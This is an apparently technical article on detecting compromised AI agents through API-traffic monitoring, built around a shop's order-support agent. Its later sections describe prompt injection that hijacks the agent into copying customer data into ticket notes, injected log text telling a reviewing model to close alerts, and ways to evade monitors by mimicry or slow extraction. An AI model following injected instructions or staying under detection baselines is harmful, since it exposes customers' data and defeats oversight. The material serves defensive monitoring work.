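Recall improved in all four cases, but the false positive rate rose in three of them. At these rates, the order-support agent would trigger between 16 and 37 false alerts a day if it handled 480 tasks a day.

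The levels contributed more than the conditions. Removing the levels lowered the F1 score on the clinic agent from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3. Removing the conditions lowered the scores to 0.892 and 0.908, respectively. Detecting wrong content also depends on the quality of the language model. Of 150 purchasing traces with a familiar sequence but the wrong content, TraceAegis detected 130 with either of the best models and 64 with the smaller Gemma-3-27B.

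The researchers also tested the system on a company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. The system detected 132 of 140 altered sequences that an internal team had created, including one where a hidden payload made the agent write its report before verifying the results. They give no false positive rate for this test.

The method needs a separate set of normal traces for each kind of agent, which Zavrak describes as a requirement for labelled templates for each scenario. The order-support agent produces enough traces in a few days, but somebody has to confirm that they are normal and collect new ones when the workflow changes.

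The algorithm also has weaknesses that the study doesn't test. It puts repeated calls to the same tool on the same level, so it would split a task that reads thirty customer records into thirty identical and familiar chains. These would pass the order check, so the shop still needs to count records. The algorithm loses information when an agent goes back a step, too. If the agent looked up an order again after requesting a refund in even one learning trace, the two tools would end up on the same level, and the system could then accept a refund with no lookup before it.

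### New kinds of data

Suppose a customer asks at 15:20 where her parcel is. The order-support agent makes its usual six calls, then one more to the customer record endpoint with the option *include=payment*. The API returns status 200 and her record, including her saved card details. The agent has made 241 calls that hour instead of 240, and seven in the task instead of six. Neither difference is significant, and the agent uses that endpoint every day. But it never received payment data in its 6,720 learning tasks, so the data category is new and gets 3.8 points.

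The baseline lists the data categories an agent has accessed, so a single request for a new category is enough to detect the change, before the agent has taken much. However, a first access doesn't prove that something is wrong. Even if a category never appears in 6,720 tasks, the agent could legitimately need it as often as once in 2,240 tasks (at 95% confidence), or about once every five days.

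The shop can decide which cases to examine first by multiplying rarity by a sensitivity weight, which runs from 1 to 5 in this example. The field labels that Chandramouli and Butcher recommend for personal, health and payment-card information are a reasonable starting point for the weights.

| Data category | Learning tasks that contained it | Rarity in points | Sensitivity | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
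| Contact details | 6,720 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Product reviews | 0 | 3.8 | 1 | 3.8 |
| Date of birth | 67 | 2.0 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Payment data | 0 | 3.8 | 5 | 19 |

An unusual request for a date of birth ranks above the agent's first access to product reviews, which seems right because the reviews are public. The weights are judgements about harm, so the priority isn't a probability of compromise.

The shop should also compare the access with the agent's purpose, preferably for each type of task. For example, the agent might need the last four digits of a card to issue a refund, but not to answer a question about delivery. If the agent is allowed to read payment data for both tasks, a permissions check won't detect the unneeded access. Chandramouli and Butcher describe the wider problem as the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone tricks a privileged program into using its authority on behalf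 of a less privileged party. An agent that follows an injected instruction fits this description closely.

The layer could also check requests for unfamiliar parameters, as Microsoft's product does using a set of expected parameters for each endpoint. But if the shop's billing system uses *include=payment* every day, that endpoint's set already includes the parameter, and the agent's first use of it may raise no alert. The shop should therefore keep a separate set for each agent.

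API changes are a common innocent cause of these alerts. If a developer adds card details to every customer record, the agent and every other client of that endpoint will start receiving payment data at the same moment, without requesting it. The agent isn't compromised, but the alert has still revealed a leak. Chandramouli and Butcher call this insufficient authorisation, where the caller is entitled to the record but not to everything in it. Labelling errors also cause false alerts.

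When an attacker wants data the agent already reads, such as contact details, only the amount can reveal that something is wrong.

### Queries that take too much

An attacker can often take data from an API by changing one number in a request. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* gives the example of a web address that contains *shop1* and returns that shop's financial information. The attacker changes *shop1* to *shop2*, and the API returns the other shop's information without checking permission. This flaw, broken object-level authorisation, is first in the API Security Top 10, a list of common API risks by the non-profit OWASP. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint warning from CISA and other US and Australian agencies, uses the flaw's older name, insecure direct object reference.

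ThreatX (2023) repeats OWASP's ratings of the flaw as widespread, easy to exploit and easy to detect. "Easy to detect" refers to finding the flaw in an API, not to noticing that someone is exploiting it.

A hijacked agent can read every customer's record without the flaw if the shop has given it that access. Unless the agent's tokens name the customer, the shop has to look for requests that resemble bulk extraction.

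| Pattern | What to measure | The order-support agent's normal behaviour | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking through identifiers | Different customers per task and per ten minutes | One customer per task | A busy hour, for the ten-minute count |
| Deep pagination | Highest page requested and total rows | First page of the order history | A customer with hundreds of orders |
| Removed filters | Whether the query specifies a customer and a date range | Always specifies both | A changed default in the agent's tool |
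| Wide field selection | Fields and data categories per response | The same few fields | A new API version |
| Export endpoints | Any call | No calls | A developer testing with the agent's key |
| Large responses | Bytes before compression, and rows | About 2 KB per customer record | A tool that now returns the full order history |
| Sensitive read, then outgoing write | Size and destination of the write | A ticket note of a few hundred bytes | A long but legitimate explanation |

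Several products look for enumeration, where a client tries many identifiers in turn. Microsoft's product counts the different parameter values that one IP address uses in 20 minutes, and a second alert counts them across all addresses in case an attacker uses several. Traceable tracks how quickly unique values appear. Indusface has a checklist that includes repeated requests where only the identifier changes, an unusual number of 403 and 404 errors, and sequential identifiers. It suggests that three or more matches probably mean enumeration.

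For a support agent, these tests should count customers per task, because its job is to look up one customer after another. Security teams should also check which traffic a product ignores. Datadog's *Resource enumeration detected* describes a rule that discards requests from local IP addresses to avoid flagging internal services. This rule could also discard requests from an agent running inside the company's network.

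Sequential customer numbers are strong evidence here because customers contact the shop in no particular order. If the shop has 50,000 customers with consecutive numbers, the chance that the next customer's number is within 10 of the last one is about 0.04%. At 480 lookups a day, this will happen by chance about once every five days, but twice in a row only once in decades. A log of keyed hashes hides the order of the numbers, so the layer has to calculate the difference between each number and the previous one before hashing them, and store only whether it was small. An attacker can avoid this test by reading customer records in random order, but the number of different customers looked up will still be high.

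Chandramouli and Butcher recommend limiting the number of items an API returns per page, and suggest a maximum of 1,000 if a typical user has 100. This doesn't limit how many pages a caller can request. With 1,000 customers per page, an attacker could list all 50,000 in 50 calls, about as many as the agent normally makes in 12 minutes. With 20 per page, the same theft would take 2,500 calls, or more than ten hours of the agent's normal traffic, so smaller pages make the theft much easier to detect from call counts.

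They also recommend limiting the dates a query can cover, for example to the last 30 days. A monitor that checks only whether a date filter exists would accept one that starts in 1972, so it should also count the rows. Wide field selection is a particular problem with GraphQL, a query language that lets the client choose which fields to request. Because GraphQL queries often share a single endpoint, a monitor can't use a list of familiar endpoints to tell a small query from a very large one. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest allowing only approved queries.

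Wallarm describes attackers who slow a service down by repeatedly calling its report endpoints, and others who extract data by sending requests that return unusually large responses. But one call to an export endpoint may be enough to steal data, and the response may be tiny because some export functions return only a link to a file in separate storage. The shop should therefore raise an alert on any export call by this agent, whatever its response size.

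A sensitive read followed by an outgoing write is often the clearest sign of theft, but the order-support agent does this in ordinary tasks when it reads a customer record and then writes a ticket note. If an attacker can see the notes on his own ticket, the agent can send him stolen data without leaving its usual endpoints. The order of calls looks normal, so the monitor should check the size of the note. Thirty customer records are 64 KB, while a typical note is a few hundred bytes. Microsoft has a similar alert for unusually large requests.

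### 400 customer records in an hour

Suppose an agent normally reads 40 customer records an hour, with a standard deviation of about 12 after allowing for daily changes in demand. A thief with a copy of its token reads another 360 an hour, bringing the total to 400. This is about 30 standard deviations above normal, so any reasonable test will detect it, and the important difference between tests is how soon they do.

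If the layer checks the total only at the end of each hour, the thief can take all 360 records before an alert. If it keeps a running total for the last 60 minutes, with a limit three standard deviations above the average, the total will exceed the limit after about six minutes and 36 stolen records. A limit of 20 customers in any ten minutes, three times the normal number, would be exceeded after just over two minutes and 13 stolen records. The shop can use both windows, since the longer one also detects smaller increases.

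The choice of what to count matters as much as the length of the time window. If the API returns one record per call, the hourly number of calls rises from 240 to 600. If it returns up to thirty, the thief needs only 12 extra calls, which is well within normal variation. All 400 records add up to less than 1 MB, so a monitor for large network transfers probably won't detect the theft either. The choice also matters for rate limits, which Chandramouli and Butcher say make extraction harder for an attacker. They recommend limits over short periods, such as one or five minutes. Limiting the number of customers looked up would slow this thief down more reliably than limiting the number of calls.

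If the thief invents a new task number for each record, the shop can still compare the number of customers whose records were read with the number of conversations in its chat system. In the attack, the agent appears to read 400 customers' records during 40 conversations. After a product recall, it might also read 400 records, but during about 400 conversations.

### Combining the signs into one score

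A single score lets the shop rank tasks that look slightly unusual in several ways. But adding up the points from every measure counts the same evidence more than once. An agent that reads thirty records instead of one also makes more calls and receives more data, so these aren't three independent reasons for suspicion.

The effect can be large. Suppose two measures follow a normal distribution and are each three standard deviations above average. The standard deviation of their sum is

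$$\operatorname{SD}(z_1+z_2)=\sqrt{2+2\rho},$$

where *ρ* is their correlation. If the measures are independent, the sum is 4.2 standard deviations above average, which should occur about once in 90,000 tasks. If their correlation is 0.9, the sum is only 3.1 standard deviations above average and should occur about once in 1,000. Treating them as independent makes the task look almost a hundred times rarer than it is.

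A simple solution is to group measures that respond to the same behaviour, take the highest score in each group, and add the groups together:

$$S=\sum_{g}\max_{i\in g}s_i.$$

The shop should use only rarity in this sum, because a rare event is evidence that something has changed. Sensitivity determines how much harm the change could do, so the shop should record it separately.

In an invented session, a delivery question contains a hidden instruction. The agent looks up the order, checks its delivery status and reads the customer's own record. It then reads seven other customers' records, the last of which includes payment data, and copies everything into a ticket note. The task takes 11 calls and raises the hourly total only slightly, to about 245, so the attack can't be detected from the hourly call rate.

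| Measure | Hijacked task | Learning tasks at least as extreme | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls in the task | 11 | 400 | 1.2 |
| Rarest step | One customer record straight after another | 20 | 2.5 |
| Data category | Payment data | 0 | 3.8 |
| Customers read | 8 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Customer data received | 17 KB | 13 | 2.7 |
| Size of ticket note | 17 KB | 0 | 3.8 |

The points add up to about 18. As a probability, this would mean that the shop could expect such a task by chance once in trillions of years, but 14 days of traffic can't support that estimate. The five measures other than the data category all reflect the same seven extra records. If the shop puts those five in one group and the category in another, the combined score is 7.7.

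Even this isn't a reliable probability. The product of two independent probabilities falls below 1% in about 5.6% of normal cases, because many different pairs of numbers have a small product. The two groups also may not be independent, since a new product feature could make the agent read more records and new data at the same time. The shop should instead check how often normal tasks reach the combined score, using tasks that it left out of the baseline. If three of 1,920 such tasks score 4 or more, roughly one normal task in 640 scores that high.

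A classifier trained on labelled attacks can instead learn the correlations and a weight for each measure. However, there are few or no real attacks on the order-support agent to train the classifier on, and synthetic ones may be a poor substitute. Zavrak cites a classifier, tested on 35,000 synthetic traces, that had a 66.7% false positive rate on benign data. At that rate, the shop would get about 320 false alerts a day.

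The layer can act before the hijacked session reaches its final score. At call 4 the agent reads a second customer's record, which brings the score to 2.5. One or two normal tasks a day reach that level, so the layer might only monitor the task more closely. At call 5 the agent requests a third customer's record, and the score rises to 3.8, higher than any in the learning period. If the layer withholds that response and stops the task, the agent will have obtained one other customer's record but won't have reached the payment data or written the note.

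## Setting thresholds and acting on alerts

The layer can score every task and every hour, but someone has to decide which scores should trigger an alert. This is difficult because compromises are rare, so even a low false positive rate can produce hundreds of false alarms for each real one.

### The base-rate problem

Axelsson showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an accurate detector can perform badly when attacks are rare. The paper begins with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives far outnumber true positives. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting the result.

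Axelsson imagines a small computer network that generates a million audit records and suffers two attacks a day. If each attack affects ten records, two records in every 100,000 belong to an attack. Even if a detector catches every attack, it must wrongly flag no more than about one record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms are real.

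The same reasoning gives the precision of any detector. Let *b* be the share of windows in which an agent is compromised (the base rate), *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Out of *N* windows, the detector correctly flags *rbN* and wrongly flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N*. Dividing the correct alerts by all alerts gives Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{compromise}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}.$$

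Suppose a company watches 200 agents in 12 hourly windows a day, which makes 72,000 windows in 30 days, and an attacker controls an agent in one of them. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the company can expect 0.9 correct alerts and 720 false alarms. Precision is 0.9 / 720.9, or about 0.12%, so staff would investigate about 800 alerts for each correct one.

To find the false positive rate that a target precision *p* requires, the company can solve the same equation for *f*:

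$$f=\frac{rb(1-p)}{p(1-b)}.$$

For one alert in ten to be real, *f* must fall to about 0.011%, which means eight false alarms a month across the fleet. Each agent could then trigger a false alarm only about once every two years.

| False positive rate per window | False alarms in 30 days | Precision at 90% recall | Precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 720 | 0.12% | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 72 | 1.2% | 0.7% |
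| 0.011% | 8 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.001% | 0.7 | 56% | 41% |

Precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall. A detector that caught every attack but also flagged 1% of normal windows would have a precision of 0.14%.

A rate as low as 0.011% is also hard to verify. Even with no false alarms, the company needs about 27,000 normal windows to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.011%. The fleet produces that many in 11 days, but a single agent would need six years.

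One real alert in ten may still be too few. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested that most would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. Axelsson expects staff to start ignoring such a detector even when they have time to check every alarm.

An hour without an alert is reassuring mainly because compromises are rare. The chance that any given window in the fleet is compromised is about 14 in a million before checking the detector, and about 1.4 in a million if the detector raises no alert.

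These calculations assume that an attack affects a single window. Axelsson notes that an intruder who uses somebody else's account may leave many more traces, as may a thief who uses an agent's token for several hours. The company could therefore wait for alerts in two consecutive windows before acting. If false alarms were independent, it would get about seven a month instead of 720 and still catch 81% of attacks that fill two windows. But false alarms tend to come in runs, since a sale or a faulty release lasts for hours, so they would fall by less than this. Waiting another hour also lets a thief who takes 360 customer records an hour take 360 more, so the rule suits slow changes better than bulk theft.

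### From a rate to a daily workload

Zavrak's XGBoost detector, which uses the content of tool calls, wrongly flagged 7.1% of normal sessions. At that rate, the order-support agent's 480 daily sessions would produce about 34 false alarms a day, which would take nearly six hours to review at ten minutes each. The rate had a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points over three runs, so the daily count could easily be 20 or 50.

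Published scores can hide this workload. In the same test, a random forest, which also combines many decision trees, caught 96.6% of attacks, compared with XGBoost's 92.7%, and had a higher F1 score (0.972 against 0.958). But it wrongly flagged 19.1% of normal sessions, which would give the shop about 92 false alarms a day. These errors hardly affected its F1 score because attacked sessions made up 86% of the dataset, whereas nearly all of the shop's sessions are normal.

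Zavrak measured these rates at a standard threshold of 0.5. An operator can raise the threshold until staff can investigate every alert, but the detector will then miss more attacks. For the order-support agent, three of the 1,920 tasks left out of the baseline had a combined score of 4 or more, so a threshold of 4 would produce about five false alarms a week. Three tasks are a small sample, so the true number could be anywhere from one a week to two a day. A fleet of 200 agents with the same workload and threshold would produce about 150 false alarms a day, which may be more than staff can investigate.

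Most alerts can be false even when there are few enough to investigate. If an attacker compromises the order-support agent once a year and the threshold catches 90% of attacks, only about one alert in 300 will come from a real attack.

### A detector that labelled no trace benign

The 66.7% false positive rate that Zavrak cites comes from a test with only 15 normal traces, reported in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025). Del Rosario trained a language model, not the tree-based classifiers that Zavrak's summary describes, and the 35,000 synthetic traces mentioned in that summary were part of the model's training data.

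Del Rosario started with an eight-billion-parameter model already trained on security texts and trained it further on 80,851 examples. 18 public datasets supplied 45,825 of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the other 35,026, which imitate OpenTelemetry traces of attacks spread over several steps. For example, one agent queries a database, another compresses the result and a third uploads it, so that no single step looks malicious. Two short rounds of training then added 141 examples to fill gaps in the model's knowledge. On 70 multiple-choice questions about security, the model scored 74.3%, up from 42.9% before this training.

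Del Rosario then had the model label 30 traces as benign, suspicious or malicious.

| | Labelled malicious | Labelled suspicious | Labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 attacks | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| 15 normal workflows | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The model labelled normal workflows malicious slightly more often than it did attacks, so its labels did not help distinguish the two in this test. If an operator also treated "suspicious" as an alert, recall and the false positive rate would both be 100%.

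Del Rosario attributes the result to the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. With few normal workflows to learn from, the model treated almost any series of steps as a threat. It labelled a routine report (query a database, generate a PDF, email it) as data exfiltration, and a check of disk space as an attempt to exhaust resources. Del Rosario tried to correct this with a longer prompt that explained that most business workflows are benign, listed the signs of benign and malicious workflows, and gave two worked examples, but the scores didn't change.

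With only 15 normal traces, the actual false positive rate could be from about 38% to 88%. The result also comes from one model with one lopsided training set, so it is poor evidence about trace-based detection in general. But the same problem would probably affect any organization that trained a classifier on a large library of attacks and a handful of its own tasks. Del Rosario proposes retraining on equal numbers of attacks and normal workflows, and hopes for a false positive rate of 30 to 50%. That would still give the order-support agent 144 to 240 false alarms a day. For now, Del Rosario recommends using the model only for monitoring and alerts, not automatic blocking, but even that seems too optimistic given the figures in the table.

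### Common causes of false alarms

Most false alarms from a learned baseline probably come from a few ordinary events, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Cause | What the order-support agent's traffic looks like | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Release | A new order of calls or larger responses, starting at about the same time in every updated copy | Check the release record, give the new version its own limits, and refit the baseline when there is enough data |
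| Retry loop | One request repeats dozens of times, usually after an error | Count different customers as well as calls, and cap the number of retries in the agent's tool code |
| Seasonal load | Hourly totals rise, but calls and records per task stay the same | Compare with the same hour in earlier weeks or with the last sale, and rely more on limits per task |
| New task type | A small share of tasks uses a new endpoint or data category | Declare the task type before launch and give it separate limits |
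| Backfill | One run reads thousands of customers' records, often at night | Give the job its own credential, with a declared time and number of records |

A backfill is a one-off job that goes through old records to add missing information. It is the hardest of these to handle because its traffic is bulk extraction, and no statistical test can distinguish it from theft. Suppose the shop wants its agent to fill in a missing delivery preference for 6,000 customers. The shop can issue a separate token that works only from 22:00 to 02:00, can read only the fields the job needs, and stops after 6,000 customers. The layer can then raise an alert on any request outside those limits, and the agent's normal baseline stays unchanged.

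Turning off alerts can help an attacker. Axelsson mentions a trick long known to security professionals of getting past an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. An attacker gets a similar opportunity on a sale weekend if the shop mutes every alert about its agent. The shop should instead raise only the hourly limit, set a date for the old limit to return, and leave the per-task limits on customers and data unchanged.

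One event can also trigger many alerts. If 60 of a company's 200 agents change their behaviour within ten minutes of an update, staff should receive one alert that lists all 60. The layer should still compare the 60 with each other, in case one has changed much more than the rest.

### Matching the response to the evidence

An operator can respond to an alert without shutting the agent down. A mild response needs less evidence because a mistake costs less. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is real, *C* the cost of the response if the agent is healthy, and *L* the loss that the response prevents if the agent is compromised. Acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

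$$p>\frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Suppose a theft of customer data would cost the shop $10,000. The layer could limit the agent to one customer record a minute. The agent normally reads 40 an hour, so most customers would notice nothing, and a false alarm might cost $10. If the limit prevents half the loss from a real attack, it is worth applying when *p* is above 0.2%. Revoking the token would prevent the whole loss, but staff would have to take over from the agent, which might cost $400, so revocation is worthwhile when *p* is above about 3.8%.

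At the threshold of 4 points, about one alert in 300 is real. That justifies slowing the agent down but not revoking its token. To revoke tokens automatically, the shop needs a stricter rule that causes no more than about 22 false alarms a year.

| Response | Harm if the agent is healthy | Evidence that could justify it | What it may fail to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the task in full | More customer data in the log | One unusual measure, such as a rare step | Everything, since it only helps the investigation |
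| Slow the agent down | Delays in busy hours | A combined score that normal tasks reach a few times a week | A small theft, or one fraudulent refund |
| Restrict it to read-only | About 13 refunds an hour wait for staff | An unusual write, such as a 17 KB ticket note | A thief with the token, who can still read customer records |
| Require human approval | Staff time and slower service | Unusual access together with a sensitive action | Actions that staff approve out of habit |
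| Revoke the token | About 40 customers an hour lose the agent | Strong evidence of theft, such as one token in use by two different clients | An injected instruction that the agent reads again with a new token |

The response should fit the kind of compromise as well as the confidence of the alert. A read-only restriction would stop a hijacked agent from copying customer data into a ticket note, but it would not stop a thief who calls the API directly with a stolen token, because the thief only needs to read the data. Revoking the token works against the thief, but some APIs verify a token's signature without checking with the authorization server that the token is still valid. The protection layer should therefore also block the revoked token until it expires.

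Limiting the response to one task further reduces the harm from a false alert. If the layer stops a support task when it requests a third customer's record, and the alert turns out to be false, one customer has to wait for a person, but the agent's other customers aren't affected.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another way to reduce the disruption from false alarms. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command, but in auto mode a language model makes most of these decisions. When the model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, so after a false alarm the agent usually has to retry only once. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over, or the program ends if there is nobody to ask.

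The shop could copy this by refusing a suspicious lookup with a clear error message, so the agent can finish the task with the data it already has. The shop would have to leave these refusals out of its count of failed requests, because a lookup refused by mistake would otherwise add to the count and might trigger another false alarm.

Microsoft's Entra ID Protection for agents connects detection to access in this way. It learns each agent's normal activity and flags unfamiliar resources and spikes in sign-ins, and an access policy can block the agents it marks as risky. All its agent detections are offline, meaning they arrive after the activity, so a block can affect only later requests. A legitimate agent that starts using a new resource after a release is also anomalous. Microsoft claims in its deployment guidance that the policy does not affect legitimate agents, but that would require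 a detector without false positives.

According to Microsoft, the report on risky agents lists each agent's risk level and its sponsors, the people responsible for it. Sending sponsors a copy of the alert makes sense because they are the most likely to know about a release or a backfill. They should not be able to close the alert alone, in case the attacker has taken over a sponsor's account.

### Review by a person

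Human approval is a reliable safeguard only if people review requests carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the model used in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

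Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake, so an engineer guarding a live system might do better. These caveats less easily explain the decline within a session, which is consistent with Axelsson's concern about operators who see too many false alarms.

Anthropic found that, in normal use, people approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. Some of the difference must come from disagreements about how to do the work, but it still suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with one command.

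A third of the order-support agent's tasks are refunds, so an employee who had to approve every refund would see about 160 requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. It would be better to ask for approval only when a task crosses the threshold, and to show the reviewer the whole task. A reviewer who sees only "Issue refund for order 58231?" has little reason to refuse. The problem is easier to see if the request adds that the customer asked about order 58213 and that order 58231 belongs to someone else.

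### Review by a language model

A language model can review far more alerts than a person can. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it reasons about the same input before deciding again. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data.

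| | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms and kept about 89% of the real unauthorised actions that the quick stage had caught. If a reviewer did equally well on the alerts from the 200-agent fleet, the 720 false alarms a month would fall to about 34. Recall would fall from 90% to 80%, and precision would rise from 0.12% to about 2.3%. Staff could easily check about one alert a day, although nearly all would still be false.

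These figures may not carry over to API traffic. The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the true share could be from about 9% to 29%. Claude Code's reviewer also has access to the user's request, which a protection layer often doesn't. Even with that information, in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

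A reviewing model adds a new risk because the log it reads may contain text from the attacker. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that attackers control many log fields, including user-agent strings, web addresses and DNS queries. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines the same risk in models that summarise logs and sort alerts. At the shop, an attacker could end his message by saying that the task is part of an approved audit and that reviewers should close any alert. The order-support agent might ignore this text, but the reviewing model could still follow it.

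Anthropic reduces this risk by showing its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes tool results, where injected instructions usually arrive, and the agent's own explanations, which might persuade the reviewer that a dangerous action is safe. In Anthropic's tests, adding both back made the reviewer worse at recognising unauthorised actions. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

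The shop can't copy this arrangement exactly, because Anthropic's reviewer treats the user's messages as the source of authority, and anyone, including an attacker, can write to the shop's chat page. The shop's reviewer should work mainly from facts that the layer derives itself, such as eight customers' records read in one conversation, a first access to payment data, and a 17 KB ticket note. An attacker can change these facts only by changing what the agent does. If the reviewer also needs to know what the customer wanted, a separate model can read the message and choose from a fixed list of labels, such as "delivery question" or "refund". An injected instruction could still make that model choose the wrong label, but it could not pass any other text to the reviewer.

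The shop should also limit what the reviewer can do. It needs no tools, and its answer can be limited to "close", "keep" or "urgent". Some alerts should always reach a person, such as an alert that an agent read payment data from another customer's record. Anthropic has a similar rule that its reviewing model should never approve data exfiltration, whatever the user has asked for.

Staff should check a sample of the alerts that the reviewer closes. Checking twenty a week would probably show whether the reviewer misjudges a common situation or whether someone has fooled it repeatedly. But the reviewer would close almost 700 of the fleet's alerts each month, so the sample could easily miss a single real attack among them.

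## How a compromised agent can stay within its baseline

Anomaly detection flags unusual traffic, so it can miss harmful actions that look normal. If an attacker gets the order-support agent to refund the wrong order, or to read a few extra customer records in a busy hour, every measurement can stay within the limits the shop learned from normal traffic. Lowering those limits doesn't solve this, because limits low enough to flag the attack would also flag many normal hours.

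### Mimicry

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, introduced the term *mimicry attack* for an intrusion that imitates normal behaviour. They studied a detector that learned which short sequences of operating-system calls a program normally makes and flagged any others. It detected a known attack on a file server. They then wrote a program to search for a version of the attack that used only normal sequences. After they made some changes to the attack, the search found a version with a similar effect. They didn't turn it into a working attack, and they tested only one attack on one server program, so the study shows that the risk exists but doesn't measure its size.

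The paper assumes that the attacker knows how the detector works and can guess most of its baseline. This seems reasonable for the order-support agent, since anyone who chats with it can work out that it deals with one customer at a time. But the paper also assumes that the attacker controls the program completely and chooses every call. Someone who injects an instruction through a customer message has to get a language model to follow an exact pattern, and the instruction usually lasts for only one conversation. A stolen token or a tampered tool gives an attacker much better control, so careful mimicry is more likely in those cases.

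Wagner and Soto advise designers to keep the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, and to check the arguments of calls and the errors they return. If an agent normally uses five endpoints and handles one customer per task, an attacker who controls it can do little without departing from its baseline. An attacker can do far more within the baseline of a general-purpose agent that uses all 60 endpoints for varied work, however good the detector is.

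### Slow extraction

Suppose a thief with a copy of the agent's token reads four extra customer records an hour. The agent normally reads 40, so if the count follows a Poisson distribution, its standard deviation is 6.3 and the three-sigma limit is 59. An hourly count of 44 is well below that limit, but over 30 twelve-hour days the thief takes 1,440 records.

A longer total makes the theft easier to detect, because the stolen records grow in proportion to time while random variation grows only with its square root. In seven days, or 84 working hours, the agent normally reads 3,360 records. With the theft it reads 3,696, and the difference in standard deviations is

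$$z=\frac{3{,}696-3{,}360}{\sqrt{3{,}360}}\approx 5.8.$$

The drawback is the delay, since the thief has 336 records by the end of the week. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can raise an alert sooner. JMP's *CUSUM and EWMA Control Charts*, a guide from a maker of statistics software, explains that an ordinary control chart judges only the current data point, whereas a CUSUM also uses past ones. Each hour, the layer updates a running sum:

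$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+x_t-\mu-k).$$

Here *x* is the number of records read in the hour, *μ* is the normal average of 40, and *k* is an allowance for random variation. SAS's *XCHART Statement* sets *k* at half the increase the operator wants to detect, so *k* is two records here. In normal hours the sum tends to fall by two an hour and stays near zero. During the theft it tends to rise by two an hour until it crosses a limit and raises an alert.

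The usual measure of such a chart is its average run length, which JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* defines as the average number of observations before a signal. It should be long for normal traffic and short during an attack. With a limit of 48 records, Poisson traffic would cause a false alarm about once every 1,000 working hours, or 83 days. The theft would cause an alert after about 23 hours, by which time the thief would have roughly 90 records.

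### Why real traffic weakens the result

Changes in demand raise the standard deviation of the agent's hourly count from 6.3 to about 12.

| | Poisson traffic (standard deviation 6.3) | More realistic traffic (standard deviation 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weekly excess | 5.8 standard deviations | 3.1 standard deviations |
| Time between false alarms with a CUSUM limit of 48 | About 1,000 hours | About 50 hours |
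| Limit that gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours | 48 records | About 130 records |
| Average time to detect the theft at that limit | About 23 hours | About 55 hours |
| Records stolen by then | About 90 | About 220 |

Even the figures in the right-hand column are optimistic because they are calculated as if each hour were independent. If demand also varies by 10% from week to week, the weekly total has a standard deviation of about 350, and the 336 stolen records are less than one standard deviation. A CUSUM can't distinguish a 10% increase caused by theft from one caused by having 10% more customers.

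Extra variance in counts also causes problems for Poisson models in other fields. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) fitted a Poisson model to the first 50 of 200 particle counts from silicon wafers in a factory, then monitored the rest. The charts raised alarms within the next 11 to 31 observations, but the paper concluded that the Poisson model was inadequate because the counts had extra variance. In a simulation for physics experiments, *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis* (2026) found that tests designed for Poisson counts gave more false positives as the extra variance grew.

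The shop's best remedy is again to compare records with conversations, since demand raises both, and to count only the records that no conversation explains. In the 14-day learning period, about 20 tasks read a second customer's record, or 0.12 an hour. Four an hour is more than 30 times that rate, so the theft would stand out on the first day. To stay hidden, the thief would have to slow down to about one record a day, or 30 a month.

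This requires a conversation count that the agent can't alter. It also works poorly for an agent that compiles reports, because one request may legitimately need five records or 5,000. A thief could open a fake conversation for each stolen record, but a token that names the logged-in customer would prevent most of this.

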